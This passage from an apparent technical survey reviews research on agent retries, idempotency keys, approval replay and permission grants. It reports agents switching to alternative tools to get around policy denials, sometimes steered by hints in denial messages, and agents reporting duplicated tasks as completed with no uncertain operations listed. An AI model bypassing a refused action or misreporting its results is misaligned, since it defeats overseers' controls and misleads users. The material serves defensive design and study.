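Three more wordings of each kind gave a similar pattern. Luna used the valid key in 27 of 120 decisions when the prompt described the extra key as some kind of recovery key, and in 113 of 120 when it used a neutral phrase. In the last row of the table, the label is almost an instruction to ignore the extra key, yet Luna still passed up a safe retry in 18 of 40 cases. It created no duplicates in that version, so a benchmark that counted only duplicates would not detect the missed retries.

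The experiment used four synthetic tasks with one decision each, and the researchers chose the phrases and planted the invalid key. The models answered with reasoning switched off. Liu and colleagues present the planted key as a stress test, not an estimate of how often such mix-ups happen, although a key from another operation could plausibly reach an agent through a log. The result is a decent argument for not letting the model choose the key, but it is weak evidence about error rates in deployed agents.

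Their second study offered no key and didn't explain what "not found" could mean. Terra chose to retry in 93% of its 384 decisions, and GPT-5.4 in 76% of its 384. Both retried 17 to 27 percentage points less often when "retry" was the first option listed. None of these retries satisfies the rule, but Liu and colleagues don't count them as violations because the prompt didn't mention that the lookup could be stale. Tool descriptions should probably include that warning. When Li removed all statements about delays and consistency from them, the rate of duplicates rose from 22% to 34% in matched episodes.

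### Checking before retrying

If a service doesn't take keys, the agent can at least check whether the action happened before repeating it. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) describes a wrapper that does this automatically. After an ambiguous reply, the wrapper waits briefly and runs a verifier, which is task-specific code that returns true, false or unknown. If the result is true, the wrapper reports success. If it is false, the wrapper repeats the call with the same key. If it is unknown, the wrapper waits and checks again, up to a fixed limit. The verifier has to test the whole intended result, because an invoice row can exist but contain the wrong amount.

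They compared the wrapper with a simple retrying agent in a simulated environment. One task was to activate a customer account and send exactly one welcome message, and the other was to record an invoice. They ran each method on each task 25 times at each of three fault levels, for a total of 300 runs, all with Google's Gemini Flash-Lite and at most one retry per operation. At the highest fault level, timeouts had a probability of 35% and delayed lookups had a probability of 25%.

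| Task and fault level | Duplicates, simple retry | Duplicates, with wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| Customer, low | 20% | 0% |
| Customer, medium | 44% | 16% |
| Customer, high | 72% | 20% |
| Invoice, low | 32% | 0% |
| Invoice, medium | 52% | 16% |
| Invoice, high | 76% | 20% |

The wrapper also raised the success rate on the customer task at high fault from 64% to 100%. These effects are large, but the comparison favors the wrapper because the simple agent's prompt told it to retry without checking and to leave out keys. The experiment therefore shows the harm from following those instructions, not how Gemini would behave without them. The paper describes the reduction in duplicates as significant in all settings, but its table has p-values of 0.0502 and 0.0622 for the customer task at low and medium fault.

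A smaller comparison tested checking separately from retrying. An agent that checked but never retried produced duplicates in about 20% of runs and succeeded in about 80%. The full wrapper did slightly worse, with duplicates in 28% of runs and success in 72%, though the difference may well be noise. Still, the comparison suggests that most of the benefit came from preventing retries.

Although the wrapper sends keys, a fifth of the wrapped runs at high fault still had duplicates, so the keys can't have covered every repeat. One possible weakness is that Mansoor and colleagues compute the key partly from a time interval. The wrapper keeps the same key for its own retry, but if the model calls the tool again later, the key may have changed. With one-hour intervals, for example, a payment at 10:59 and another attempt at 11:01 would have different keys.

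### Why checking cannot always work

A better verifier would help, but Li proves that no amount of checking is enough in general. Suppose a payment without a key times out at time t₀. In one situation the request has vanished. In the other, the bank will carry it out at t₀ + δ. Now take any strategy that relies only on what the agent can observe and that is certain to complete the task within time T if the request has vanished. In that situation only a second payment can complete the task, so the strategy must send one by t₀ + T. Let λ be the delay before a completed payment appears in the list. If

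δ > T + λ

then every lookup before the second payment gives the same result in both situations. The strategy therefore sends the second payment in both, and when the original request eventually goes through, the supplier has $1,600.

If the agent always pays within ten minutes of a lost request, and the list is two minutes behind, any request that takes more than twelve minutes causes a double payment. Making the agent wait longer raises T but doesn't remove the problem, as long as δ has no known limit.

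The theorem applies only to strategies that are certain to complete the task. An agent that may give up and ask a person can avoid the duplicate. An agent that knows an upper bound Δ on how long a request can stay in flight can also avoid it by waiting until t₀ + Δ + λ before it checks the outcome. Li observes that few services document such a bound.

An agent can avoid this dilemma by sending an idempotency key with the request. Li's second proof shows that the agent can safely repeat the request with the same key until it gets an acknowledgement, if the service executes the request at most once per key and returns the original outcome for repeats. Real services meet these conditions only partly. The proof assumes that keys never expire, and Stripe's API v1 may keep returning a saved error.

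### How often agents duplicate actions

Li also measured the problem with a benchmark called Limbo. It simulates six services, including billing, email and software deployment, and injects faults into twelve kinds of task, such as charging several customers or announcing a release. A program grades each run against a ledger of what the services actually did, and counts a duplicate charge even if the agent later refunds it. The whole study covers 25,930 runs with nine models.

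The table gives the share of runs with a duplicate. The first column combines faults that an immediate lookup can resolve: a lost reply, a misleading server error, and a batch that stopped halfway. The second column covers a request that was still in flight and took effect 90 simulated seconds after the agent sent it.

| Model | Lookup can resolve the fault | Request still in flight |
|---|---|---|
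| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 25% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0% | 46% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1% | 65% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14% | 59% |
| Grok 4.7 | 11% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 21% | 71% |
| MAI-Code 1.1 Flash | 43% | 70% |
| GPT-4.1 (incomplete data) | 83% | 84% |

Better models almost always handle the first kind of fault correctly because they check before they retry, but checking misleads them on the second kind. The first six models in the table produced duplicates in an average of 56% of runs with the second kind of fault. The confidence intervals are wide (13% to 42% for GPT-6 Astra), so small differences between models mean little.

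Waiting often failed because the agents timed the wait from the error, when the request could still be in flight. In Limbo, the folder of sent emails can be two minutes behind, so an email that goes out 90 seconds after the request may not appear until 210 seconds after it. An agent that checks the folder two minutes after the error may find nothing and send the email again. All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before repeating an in-flight request created a duplicate.

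A slow lookup can thus be worse than none. Across the faults in both columns, the six stronger models duplicated about 30% of actions that they could look up but not protect with a key. When they had no way to check, they duplicated only 13%, because they asked the simulated human operator in 87% of those cases. This doesn't mean designers should remove lookups, because Limbo's operator could see the true outcome and always answered correctly, which a real operator may not.

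Li's figures may also understate the problem, because every task ended with a sentence asking for each action to happen exactly once. In a comparison of six models, duplicates rose without that sentence from 12% to 22% for resolvable faults, and from 58% to 71% for requests in flight.

In a supporting test by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol left the matter unresolved in all 128 decisions, but in Limbo it duplicated 65% of in-flight requests. These results don't contradict each other, because the tests differ in tasks, settings and stated guarantees. An agent in Limbo could make up to 40 tool calls, and caution at one decision doesn't prevent a retry a few calls later.

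### Waiting compared with keys

Li tested waiting by making the host delay each repeat and then check. When every in-flight request took 90 seconds, waiting two minutes plus the lookup's known delay produced exactly the right result in 99% of runs, compared with 93% for keys. Waiting is a good solution if the service guarantees a short limit on how long requests can stay in flight.

Waiting works badly when delays vary widely. With delays between 40 seconds and two hours, even an assumed limit of one hour gave the right result in only 84% of runs, and the average run took about 50 simulated minutes. When the host attached keys automatically, 94% of runs gave the right result, and the average run took 1.5 simulated minutes. The percentages depend on the distribution of delays Li chose, but any finite wait fails for requests that take longer.

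In another version of the environment, every tool that could create a duplicate accepted a key, and nothing else changed. The four models in this test attached keys in 98% of runs with faults, and the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. For in-flight requests, agents reused the original key in 432 repeats and created no duplicates. In 56 other repeats the first attempt had no key, and 68% of those led to duplicates. In two cases an agent made up a new key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both retries duplicated the action.

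Keys also handle cases where the network delivers one request twice. No retry policy can, because the agent receives a success message and has no error to react to. With the original tools, the six stronger models had duplicates in 74% of these runs. In the four-model test, making keys available everywhere reduced the rate from 74% to 7%, and having the host attach them reduced it to zero.

### Keeping the key in the host

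Li recommends that the host assign one key to each intended action and replace any other key that the model supplies on a retry. This would also have prevented Luna's mistakes, because a prompt that offers a "candidate recovery key" can't change which key the host uses. The host still has to recognize when two calls are meant to make the same payment, which is easier for the invoice agent because invoices have numbers.

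The key must exist before the first request goes out and survive a crash. Akka's *How do you retry an agent step without repeating its side effect?*, a guide from a software vendor, recommends that the host also record whether each call ran and check that record before a retry. The host can then skip a payment that it has already seen succeed. But the guide goes too far in suggesting that the record prevents a second call even when the provider doesn't support keys, because the record can't contain a result that never arrived. For that case, Akka rightly recommends marking the call as unresolved and passing it to a person.

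Automatic retries below the model cause more errors if they don't carry idempotency keys. When Li added a client that silently retried timeouts and server errors up to three times, the share of runs with exactly the right effects fell from 72% to 50%. If a call succeeded but its reply was lost, the client repeated the call and duplicated its effect before the model could check.

A host's messages to the model can lead to duplicate calls even when the host checks before retrying. Li tested a safeguard that checked before identical retries and told the model it would do so. When requests were still in flight, GPT-6 Sol asked the operator in 3% of runs with the safeguard, compared with 12% without it, and its duplicates rose from 50% to 71%. The model had apparently relied on the check, which couldn't detect the pending request. Li suggests attaching keys silently, or telling the model that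 the outcome is unknown without promising to resolve it.

The host also needs to report unresolved calls directly to the user. In the main experiment, agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the 1,279 runs that produced a duplicate, and in 80% they also listed no uncertain operations. A user who read only such a report would have had no reason to check the bank account.

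## How one approval comes to cover several actions

The invoice agent's third rule requires the user to approve each payment, but a retry can still pay the supplier twice on one approval. Suppose the user approves an $800 payment, and the host turns that approval into a single-use token. The bank pays, but its confirmation gets lost, so the agent proposes the payment again. The host finds that the user has approved an $800 payment to this supplier and issues a new token. The payment tool accepts the new token because it hasn't been used, and the supplier receives a total of $1,600.

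Xu and colleagues call this semantic replay. In ordinary token replay, someone presents a used token again, which a host can stop by keeping a list of used tokens. In semantic replay, the user's decision is reused with a new token each time, so the list doesn't help. An honest agent can cause this without any attacker by retrying after a timeout. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026) raises the same concern about AP2, Google's protocol for payments by agents. Automatic retries, parallel tool calls and delegation all complicate the assumption that an agent uses each authorization exactly once.

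An idempotency key prevents the second payment only if the host doesn't create a new key along with the new token.

### How often agents propose the action again

Xu and colleagues gave agents an uncertain result after each of 282 high-risk actions, such as payments, messages and credential changes. They tested three model families with four kinds of uncertain result and three random seeds, for 10,152 runs in total. The agent proposed an equivalent call again in 4,036 of these runs (39.8%).

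| What happened after the first call | Runs with an equivalent second proposal |
|---|---|
| The acknowledgement got lost | 58% |
| The call timed out | 46% |
| The result was ambiguous | 31% |
| Another agent took over, or the workflow restarted | 24% |

The rates for the three model families ranged from 36% to 44%, so the behavior isn't limited to one of them. The rate was highest when the acknowledgement was lost, which is the worst case because the action had already happened. But every run in this experiment had an uncertain outcome. Agents in ordinary use mostly get clear answers, so they probably repeat a much smaller share of their actions.

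A second proposal is not necessarily a mistake, since a call that timed out may have failed. The harm depends on what the host does next. A baseline host that tracked only token identifiers issued a fresh token for each of the 4,036 repeats. This result follows from the baseline's design, so it shows what such a host can't prevent but doesn't measure how many real hosts work this way.

### Checking authority and counting its use

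The second payment would pass even a better permission check because, like the first, it has the right supplier and amount, and the user approved it. The host has to check whether an action is allowed and also count how many times it has already used the approval.

Xu and colleagues tested these two jobs separately in 282 workflows. Each workflow contained an action the user hadn't authorized, a change of arguments after approval, a request for a fresh token on a used approval, and a second use of the same token. The table shows how often each failure went unblocked. Progent is a published system of permission rules for agents, and SUDP is a protocol that ties each single-use grant to one exact operation.

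| Control | Unauthorized action | Changed arguments | Fresh token for a used approval | Same token used twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Authority check only | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Count of uses only | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Progent | 11% | 17% | 100% | 100% |
| SUDP | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Authority check and CapLease | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The workflows are designed to trigger every failure, so the zeros and hundreds show which control covers which failure but don't measure how common the failures are. In SUDP's row, the grants are exact and work only once, but one user confirmation can still produce another grant. AgentCap's single-use tokens leave the same gap.

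### How CapLease keeps count

CapLease, the system in the last row, is Xu and colleagues' own design. It keeps a lasting record of what the user decided, and treats each token as a copy of that record. The record begins with the identity of the action:

σ = (P_u, h_c, h_a, R)

P_u is the user, h_c identifies the operation, h_a identifies all its arguments, and R is the resource it acts on. For the invoice agent, these could be the user's account, "pay", $800 to this supplier for this invoice, and the company's bank account. The identity leaves out details that change when an agent retries, such as the session, the task and the calling agent. CapLease stores those separately to restrict who can use the approval. A restarted workflow therefore doesn't get a new approval just because it has a new session number.

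The record also contains the confirmation event e_u, which is the user's answer to one particular prompt, and the budget b, which is the number of times the action may happen. Together they define the authorization:

α = (σ, e_u, b)

The host's ledger accepts only one record for each combination of σ and e_u. If the agent proposes the $800 payment again, the host returns the existing record without adding to the budget. Allowing only one record per action would be too strict, because a company might send the same supplier $800 every month. With CapLease, the user confirms again next month, and that confirmation creates a new record.

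Each use in the budget then moves through three states:

Issued → Prepared → Committed

When the user approves the $800 payment, the ledger contains one Issued use. Just before the host calls the payment tool, it changes that use to Prepared in a single indivisible step, so if two agents try at once, only one succeeds. This step also creates the idempotency key:

k = H(ν ‖ j ‖ tool)

The key is a hash of the record's number ν, the use's number j within the budget, and the tool's name. The host sends the payment with this key and marks the use Committed when it receives a receipt with the same key. If the receipt is lost, the use stays Prepared, and the host can retry only with the same key. The user can revoke the approval while it is Issued, but not once it is Prepared, because the payment may already have been sent.

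Xu and colleagues prove that this gives

effects ≤ admitted uses ≤ issued uses ≤ b

The proof assumes that the host recognizes equivalent calls correctly, has accurate information about its tools, and gives each confirmation a stable identifier. It also assumes authenticated users and records, and a ledger that survives crashes and never reverts to an earlier state. The leftmost inequality further requires the receiving service to honor the key. In a control test with a service that didn't, a crash between the effect and the receipt caused a duplicate. CapLease can ensure that the host admits a payment only once, but the bank must honor the key to prevent a duplicate transfer.

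Using a service that honored keys, the researchers killed and restarted the software at twelve different points across 12,000 test schedules and found no duplicate effects. They also tested budgets of 1, 2, 5 and 10 uses. All 1,128 legitimate budgets could be used in full, so the design did not achieve safety by refusing every action.

Wrong information about a tool is much more damaging. When tools that change things were marked as read-only, 97% of 9,584 security cases ended in an unsafe action, because the authority check let the calls through. An accurate count is of little use if the host has no record that a tool needs approval.

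When an agent delegates work to a second agent, it must reserve part of its own budget for that work, so the two can't both spend the same approval. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) notes that CapLease has no theorem for budgets that several agents divide and later recombine.

Developers don't need CapLease itself, which may be the most useful result for them. Xu and colleagues also built a plain server ledger with the same records and the same three states. CapLease gives the agent a signed document that describes the approval, while the server ledger gives it only a reference number. Both versions passed every replay and recovery test on all 282 actions. The protection comes from the stored record, so a company with a payments database could add one there.

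### One confirmation, or two?

The scheme depends on counting each confirmation only once. If the host shows the same prompt again after a lost connection, the answer has to count as the same confirmation event. Otherwise, one decision creates two records, each with its own budget.

Joshi describes a related error in hosts that keep a single slot for the "current request". If a new prompt replaces the old one while the user is answering, the answer can approve a request that the user never saw. An agent that retries while its first request is still open could cause this error. Joshi proposes giving each request its own identifier and rejecting any answer whose identifier is unknown or belongs to a request that has already been answered.

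A user can also confirm the same payment twice by mistake. Suppose the $800 payment times out, and the host asks "Pay $800 to this supplier?" again. The user may assume that the first attempt failed and say yes. If the host counts this as a new confirmation event, CapLease will open a second record and allow a second payment, and its accounts will still be correct. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), a paper on the design of approval prompts, recommends that a prompt state the combined effect of the pending action and the relevant history. Here, the prompt should tell the user that an earlier $800 payment for the same invoice may already have gone through.

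### Approvals that come back after a rollback

Many agent frameworks store the record of an approval inside the saved state of the run, so restoring an earlier save can erase the record that the approval was used. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) audited ten frameworks and found this problem in five of them: the OpenAI Agents SDK, LangGraph, Google ADK, Agno and Pydantic AI. Each of the five counts an approval as used only within the current state of the run, and the approved call executed a second time after the run was rolled back and resumed.

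Going back to a checkpoint is a normal way to recover from a crash, so this could easily happen without an attacker. Xu and colleagues therefore assume a ledger that never reverts. The agent's conversation can safely return to an earlier point, but the record of used approvals must not be rolled back with it.

The approval gates in two other frameworks, CrewAI and AutoGen, passed the test because they require a new approval for every call. This is safe on the software side, but it relies on the user to notice that the second request is a repeat.

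Agno's results also depended on the version. In releases 3.0.9 and 3.0.10, replaying an approved call executed it twice. Release 3.1.3 executed the replayed call once, but a rollback still caused a duplicate. Kodathala and colleagues tested each framework's documented approval feature with a stand-in for the model, so the results show what developers get by default.

AP2 leaves a similar job to the developer. A user can give an agent a spending budget, but it limits total spending only if the developer's software stores past payments and adds them up.

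### Recognizing the same action

To count uses, the host must recognize when two calls would do the same thing. *Faramesh* (2026), a design for a layer that checks agents' actions, gives an example of two such calls. One has the tool "deploy", the service "payments" and the environment "prod". The other has the action "release", the target "payments" and the environment "production". A plain text comparison would treat them as different actions, but the system converts both into one standard form and computes the same hash from each.

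Models sometimes word a call differently from the one the user approved. *DelegationBench* (2026), a test of when agents should ask before acting, let agents continue after a fixed approval and compared each resulting call with the approved one. Human auditors judged all 40 calls in their sample equivalent to the approved ones. Yet for one model, Qwen, a strict comparison of arguments accepted only 6 of 10 calls. A host that relied on strict comparison would often ask users to approve the same action again.

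Xu and colleagues tested conversion rules for individual tools on pairs of calls they wrote for 27 high-risk tools: 324 equivalent pairs and 324 pairs with different effects. The rules reduced the share of equivalent calls that went unrecognized from 13.9% to 0.9%. None of the pairs with different effects received the same identity, but with a sample of 324, the true rate of this error could still be as high as about 1%.

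If CapLease fails to recognize a repeated payment, the new call doesn't match the user's earlier confirmation either, so the host should ask again. The user may then approve the repeat because it looks like a new payment. If CapLease instead gives two different payments the same identity, approval of one can cover the other, and the user is never asked about the second. It therefore makes sense that CapLease rejects ambiguous calls.

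Somebody has to decide which differences matter for each tool. If an agent changes a payment's memo from "Invoice 1047" to "Invoice 1047, second attempt", the payment is the same, but a change of the same size in an email could alter the whole message. No general rule about free text can handle both, so the conversion rules have to be specific to each tool.

### When a failed attempt should use up an approval

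An approval can also run out too early. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, describe a case from a simulated airline's customer service, where their system checks the agent's calls against rules compiled from the airline's written policy. The customer confirmed a booking, but the first call failed because of a data-format error unrelated to permission. The agent retried without telling the customer, and the system blocked the retry because the first attempt had used up the confirmation. The agent then apologized for a "system restriction" and handed the customer over to a human, although a second confirmation would have satisfied the rule.

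Yu and colleagues designed the rule to work this way. They argue that a silent retry needs new authorization because an agent that keeps retrying on its own can drift far from what the user approved. This reasoning is good for revisions but weak for exact repeats, which can't drift because their arguments are the same. A repeat may instead duplicate the action, depending on what happened to the first attempt.

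| First attempt | Same call again | Changed call |
|---|---|---|
| The service rejected it before acting | Allow under the same approval | Allow only if the change leaves the approved action the same; otherwise ask |
| The outcome is unknown | Allow only with the original idempotency key | Refuse until the outcome is known |
| It succeeded | Refuse, because the approval is used up | Treat as a new action and ask |

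If the service rejected the booking before acting on it, an identical retry would do exactly what the user already approved, so asking again gives them nothing new to consider. If the outcome is unknown, asking again without explaining that is worse than not asking, because the user doesn't know the outcome either and may authorize a duplicate booking.

When an agent revises a call before retrying it, the host has to compare the new call with what the user saw. In the airline case, Yu and colleagues describe the retry as the same booking and don't mention whether its arguments changed. The arguments probably did change, since a request with the same format error would normally fail again. Suppose the agent corrected a date from "5/11" to "2026-11-05". The booking is the same if the user meant November 5, but different if the user meant May 11. Because correcting a format can change the action,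 a host shouldn't allow all such corrections automatically. It could compare the corrected date with the one in the confirmation prompt, and ask the user again only if the dates differ or the prompt was ambiguous.

A call can also change between approval and execution. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* recommends tying an approval to the exact tool, item and recipient, and checking again if the arguments change after review. Kodathala and colleagues' own design, a gateway between the agent and its tools, is stricter. It stores the call the user approved and executes that version, and if the agent resubmits the call with different arguments, the gateway runs nothing.

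Several frameworks in their audit lack this protection. LangGraph and Agno execute whatever arguments are in the saved state when the run resumes, and Pydantic AI uses the arguments in the message history it receives. The OpenAI Agents SDK rejects a resumed run if the arguments have changed, but it is one of the five frameworks that execute a call twice after a rollback. A host can therefore tie an approval to one call without tracking how many times that call runs.

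If a host records an approval only as used or unused, it also matters when the host changes the record. NOMOS and the gateway by Kodathala and colleagues mark an approval as used when the attempt begins, so a harmless failure uses it up. If a host waits until the call has succeeded, a crash just after a payment leaves the approval available for another payment.

CapLease's Prepared state avoids this choice. The approval belongs to one attempt and one key until the outcome is clear, so it covers an identical repeat but not a different payment. But the design has no step that returns a Prepared use to Issued after a definite rejection. Adding one would be reasonable, as long as the service confirms that the request failed permanently and had no effect. Liu and colleagues require the same evidence before a retry without a key.

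If every attempt uses up a confirmation, an agent also can't carry out several changes that a user approved at once. Yu and colleagues applied their rules to recordings of an agent that had worked without them. In runs where that agent completed its task, the confirmation rule would have refused 5 of 6 bookings. Most refusals of this kind occurred when an agent made a second change after a single yes. That isn't always wrong, because a customer who says yes to "I'll change your flight and add a bag" has approved both.

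The measured violation rate for the unguarded airline agent falls from 66.3% to 36.8% if one yes counts as approval for a whole announced batch instead of a single change. A host could handle a batch by recording one approved use for each action on the list. The customer's yes would then cover the new flight and the bag, but not a second bag.

### "Always allow"

Many hosts let the user approve future calls along with the current one, which creates a standing grant. Microsoft's *Explore Agentic Development*, part of the VS Code editor's documentation, separates a grant's scope from its duration. A user can approve one exact command, every command that starts the same way, or all terminal commands. Each choice can last for the session, for the project or permanently.

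The breadth of the grant determines which retries run without another prompt, assuming that no other rule applies:

| Grant | Same call again | Same tool, changed arguments | Different tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact command | Runs | Host asks | Host asks |
| Command prefix | Runs | Runs if the command begins the same way | Host asks |
| Whole tool | Runs | Runs | Host asks |

One approval can cover many commands in GitHub's Copilot CLI, a coding agent for the command line. According to its documentation, if Copilot asks to run "rm ./this-file.txt", which deletes one file, and the user approves the tool for the session, Copilot can then run any "rm" command without asking, including one that deletes everything in the folder. If the first deletion failed because the agent had the wrong file name, it could retry with a pattern that matches far more files, and the user wouldn't get another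 prompt.

Claude Code's grants are usually narrower. When it asks to run "npm test", which runs a project's tests, the user can choose not to be asked again about "npm test *". The asterisk stands for any further text, so the agent can retry the tests with different options, which is useful because tests often fail and need several attempts. According to Anthropic, the saved rule also applies to future sessions in the same repository, and Claude Code offers to save a rule only when the prompt can show everything the rule would allow. If the user approves a chain of commands this way, Claude Code saves a separate rule for each part that needs approval, up to five. A later retry of one part then runs without a prompt, even outside the original chain.

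A prefix can also be inconveniently narrow. Anthropic warns that a rule meant to allow downloads from GitHub's site fails to match if the agent puts an option before the address or uses "https" instead of "http". An agent that changes such details on each attempt would trigger a series of permission prompts, and the user might respond by granting something broader. Joshi reports one case of harmless requests leading people toward a more permissive mode.

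The agent can also influence how broad the grant is. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, may suggest a prefix when it requests wider access, and the documentation advises users to review the suggestion carefully. If the user accepts a prefix that is too short, it may cover commands they haven't considered as well as the retry in question.

A whole-tool grant would be the riskiest kind of approval for the payment tool. OpenAI's Agents SDK guide, *Human-in-the-loop*, describes an "alwaysApprove" option that keeps a tool approved for the rest of the run. If the user chose it for the first $800 payment, the agent could then pay other amounts to other suppliers, as far as the remaining rules allowed. The grant also survives when the developer saves the run and resumes it later. Copilot's session grant ends when the user resumes the session, so the user gets a new prompt. This helps because an agent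 that resumes after a crash may not know which payments it has already made.

Even the narrowest grant doesn't prevent duplicates. A grant for exactly "pay $800 to this supplier" blocks a changed amount or recipient, but it lets the agent make the same payment any number of times. When a command needs to leave the sandbox, Crewroom, Joshi's host, matches it to a standing grant only if every byte is the same, so a small revision doesn't match but an exact repeat does. The usual "always allow" button limits which actions a grant covers, but not how many times the agent can use it.

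In Kodathala and colleagues' gateway, a user can tick "allow similar" to let one approval cover several actions. The gateway then fixes every argument except an amount, which can vary up to a cap, and some free text of limited length. The recipient can never change. The grant applies to one tool in one session, and has a maximum number of uses, a maximum total and an expiry time. Whatever the grant allows, the user has to approve again after a set amount of activity, by default five actions or $200 within ten minutes.

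These limits help only if the user reads the prompt. Kodathala and colleagues simulated an agent that tried to send something to a recipient the user hadn't chosen. With a simulated user who read the main details but sometimes missed a change, offering a grant reduced the agent's success rate from 20% to zero. With a simulated user who approved 30% of prompts without reading them, it raised the rate from 30% to 70%, because one careless approval also covered later uses. The researchers chose these error rates, so the figures don't predict how real people behave. But the mechanism is plausible, and it suggests leaving standing grants out of payment prompts. In Claude Code, a developer can get this effect with an ask rule for the payment tool, because ask rules take precedence over any saved "don't ask again" rule.

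## What agents do after a call is refused

Suppose the invoice agent tries to pay a $1,200 invoice, and the host refuses because the amount is over the $1,000 cap. The agent still has the user's instruction to get the supplier paid and an email tool that the rules don't cover. It can stop and tell the user about the refusal, or email the accounts department and ask for the same payment.

What an agent does after a refused call depends partly on the text it receives after the refusal. Lian and colleagues measured how often models then use another tool to achieve the effect the refused call would have had, and how much one sentence of well-meant advice changes that rate.

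### How a denial reaches the model

The three hosts that Lian and colleagues examined return a denial as ordinary result text, in the same form as a technical error. The software records that it refused the call, but that record doesn't reach the model. OpenAI's Agents SDK sends a denial through the same code path as a tool error. For tools connected through MCP, it also leaves out the protocol's error flag. Gemini CLI has an internal label for policy violations but doesn't pass it to the model. Codex CLI uses the same error type for calls blocked by a hook as for other tool errors.

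A denial is often clear on its own, but advice included with it can undermine it. Current guidance is for tool developers to include next steps in error messages, because this helps agents recover from faults. For example, "If the payment tool is unavailable, email the accounts department" is good advice during an outage, but after a refusal it points the agent to a way around the rule.

A hint can accompany a denial without anyone intending harm. The service behind a tool may check permissions itself and return the refusal and the hint in one message. In Gemini CLI and Codex CLI, the person who writes the policy can add free text to a denial. A hint can also arrive in the result of another tool the agent calls later.

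Lian and colleagues counted how often denial messages point the agent to another way to continue. In public policy files for Gemini CLI, at least 62 of 403 distinct denial messages did. In a smaller sample for Claude Code, 53 of 84 blocking rules did. Of the 99 most downloaded MCP servers in a public software registry, at least 26 return failure messages with recovery hints.

Most of the advice in these denials is harmless. A rule that protects a password file may suggest editing a template instead, which is what the agent should do. But one policy blocks a file-deletion command and suggests using a file manager, which can delete the same files. The other rules and the sandbox determine whether such advice leads to a forbidden result, so these counts show how often denials include advice, not how often the advice does damage.

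### The controlled study

Lian and colleagues built 43 scenarios about files, email and calendars, payments, cloud systems, software deployment, and customer or employee records. In each one, the user makes a request, the agent's first tool call fails, and one other tool could produce the same effect. They rated 24 as high-risk, including one that involves a $48,500 payment without the required second approver and another that involves turning off a user's multifactor authentication.

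The design varies how the first call fails and whether the agent has an alternative tool. The call fails with a policy denial, a technical fault, or no stated reason. The agent then has either no alternative or one that comes with no hint, a hint in an unrelated tool's result, or a hint in the failure message. This gives 3 × 4 = 12 conditions. With five trials for each of the 43 scenarios in each condition, a full set is 43 × 12 × 5 = 2,580 runs per model. Eight of the nine models completed the full set and the ninth completed 2,416 runs, for a total of 23,056.

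In these runs, the researchers wrote the conversation up to the failure, and the model then acted freely for at most six steps with simulated tools. A program counted a switch if the model called the alternative tool with arguments that would produce the effect. A switch after a fault is a successful recovery, because the user wants the effect and the rules permit it, while the same switch after a denial is a bypass.

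Each denial explicitly gave the status "denied", cited the host's policy as the source and stated what the policy forbade. The prohibition covered the whole effect, so the model couldn't comply by doing part of the task.

The table gives the percentage of runs in which each model switched tools. It covers the 35 ordinary requests and leaves out eight improper ones, such as a request to delete one's own access log. When there was a hint, it was in the failure message.

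| Model | Denial, no hint | Denial, hint | Fault, no hint | Fault, hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 29 | 100 | 38 | 99 |
| Kimi K2.6 (incomplete data) | 30 | 88 | 67 | 95 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 22 | 86 | 50 | 99 |
| GPT-5 nano | 15 | 77 | 65 | 97 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 19 | 75 | 53 | 94 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 3 | 72 | 17 | 95 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4 | 46 | 21 | 84 |
| Kimi K3 | 18 | 17 | 55 | 62 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 6 | 3 | 27 | 43 |

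Without a hint, the models switched tools in 3% to 30% of runs after a denial. Every model switched more often after a fault, by 9 to 50 percentage points, so the stated reason had some effect on all of them. When the message gave no reason, each model's switch rate was within 9 points of its rate after a fault. The models apparently treat further attempts as allowed unless the message indicates otherwise.

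One sentence of advice raised the rate after a denial by 42 to 71 percentage points in seven of the nine models, to between 46% and 100%. These increases are far larger than chance could explain with 175 runs in almost every cell.

With the hint, the gap between how often models switched after a fault and after a denial shrank in five models and grew in the other four. GPT-4o mini switched in almost every run in both cases, which fits Lian and colleagues' conclusion that the hint removes much of the distinction between a denial and a fault. For GPT-5.6 Luna, however, the gap grew from 17 points to 38, because the hint increased recoveries more than bypasses. A hint seems to push most models toward switching whatever the reason for the failure, but some still take the reason into account.

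### The models that resisted

Kimi K3 and DeepSeek Flash bypassed denials about as often with the hint as without it. After a denial with a hint, DeepSeek Flash usually answered the user in text instead of calling another tool. But Kimi K3 recovered from faults in only 62% of runs and DeepSeek Flash in 43%, while the other seven models recovered in 84% to 99%. No model in the study had both a low bypass rate and a high recovery rate when the failure message included the hint.

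Two models are too few to establish a trade-off between safety and usefulness, although this looks like one. Kimi K3 did noticeably better when the hint came from an unrelated tool, recovering from 79% of faults and bypassing 21% of denials, a gap of 58 points. A model can evidently use advice after a fault and mostly ignore it after a denial, although none of the nine models did so reliably.

### Wording, severity and prepared conversations

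Because the hint might have read too much like an order, the researchers tried other wordings on four of the models, with the hint in an unrelated tool's result. Directly recommending a call to the other tool changed the bypass rate by at most five points compared with the neutral sentence. Merely naming a related tool still had a large effect, even though the tool was already on the models' list. GPT-6 Luna bypassed 76% of denials after this mention, compared with 83% after the neutral sentence, and GPT-4o mini bypassed 59%, compared with 97%.

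The models weren't much more careful when the stakes were higher. With the hint in the denial, the bypass rate across all nine models was 62% in high-risk scenarios, 60% in medium-risk scenarios and 48% in low-risk scenarios, though the low-risk figure rests on only three scenarios. On the improper requests, where the user asks the agent to tamper with a control meant to check that user, the six OpenAI models bypassed 40% to 80% of denials, while Kimi K3 and DeepSeek Flash each bypassed at most 15%.

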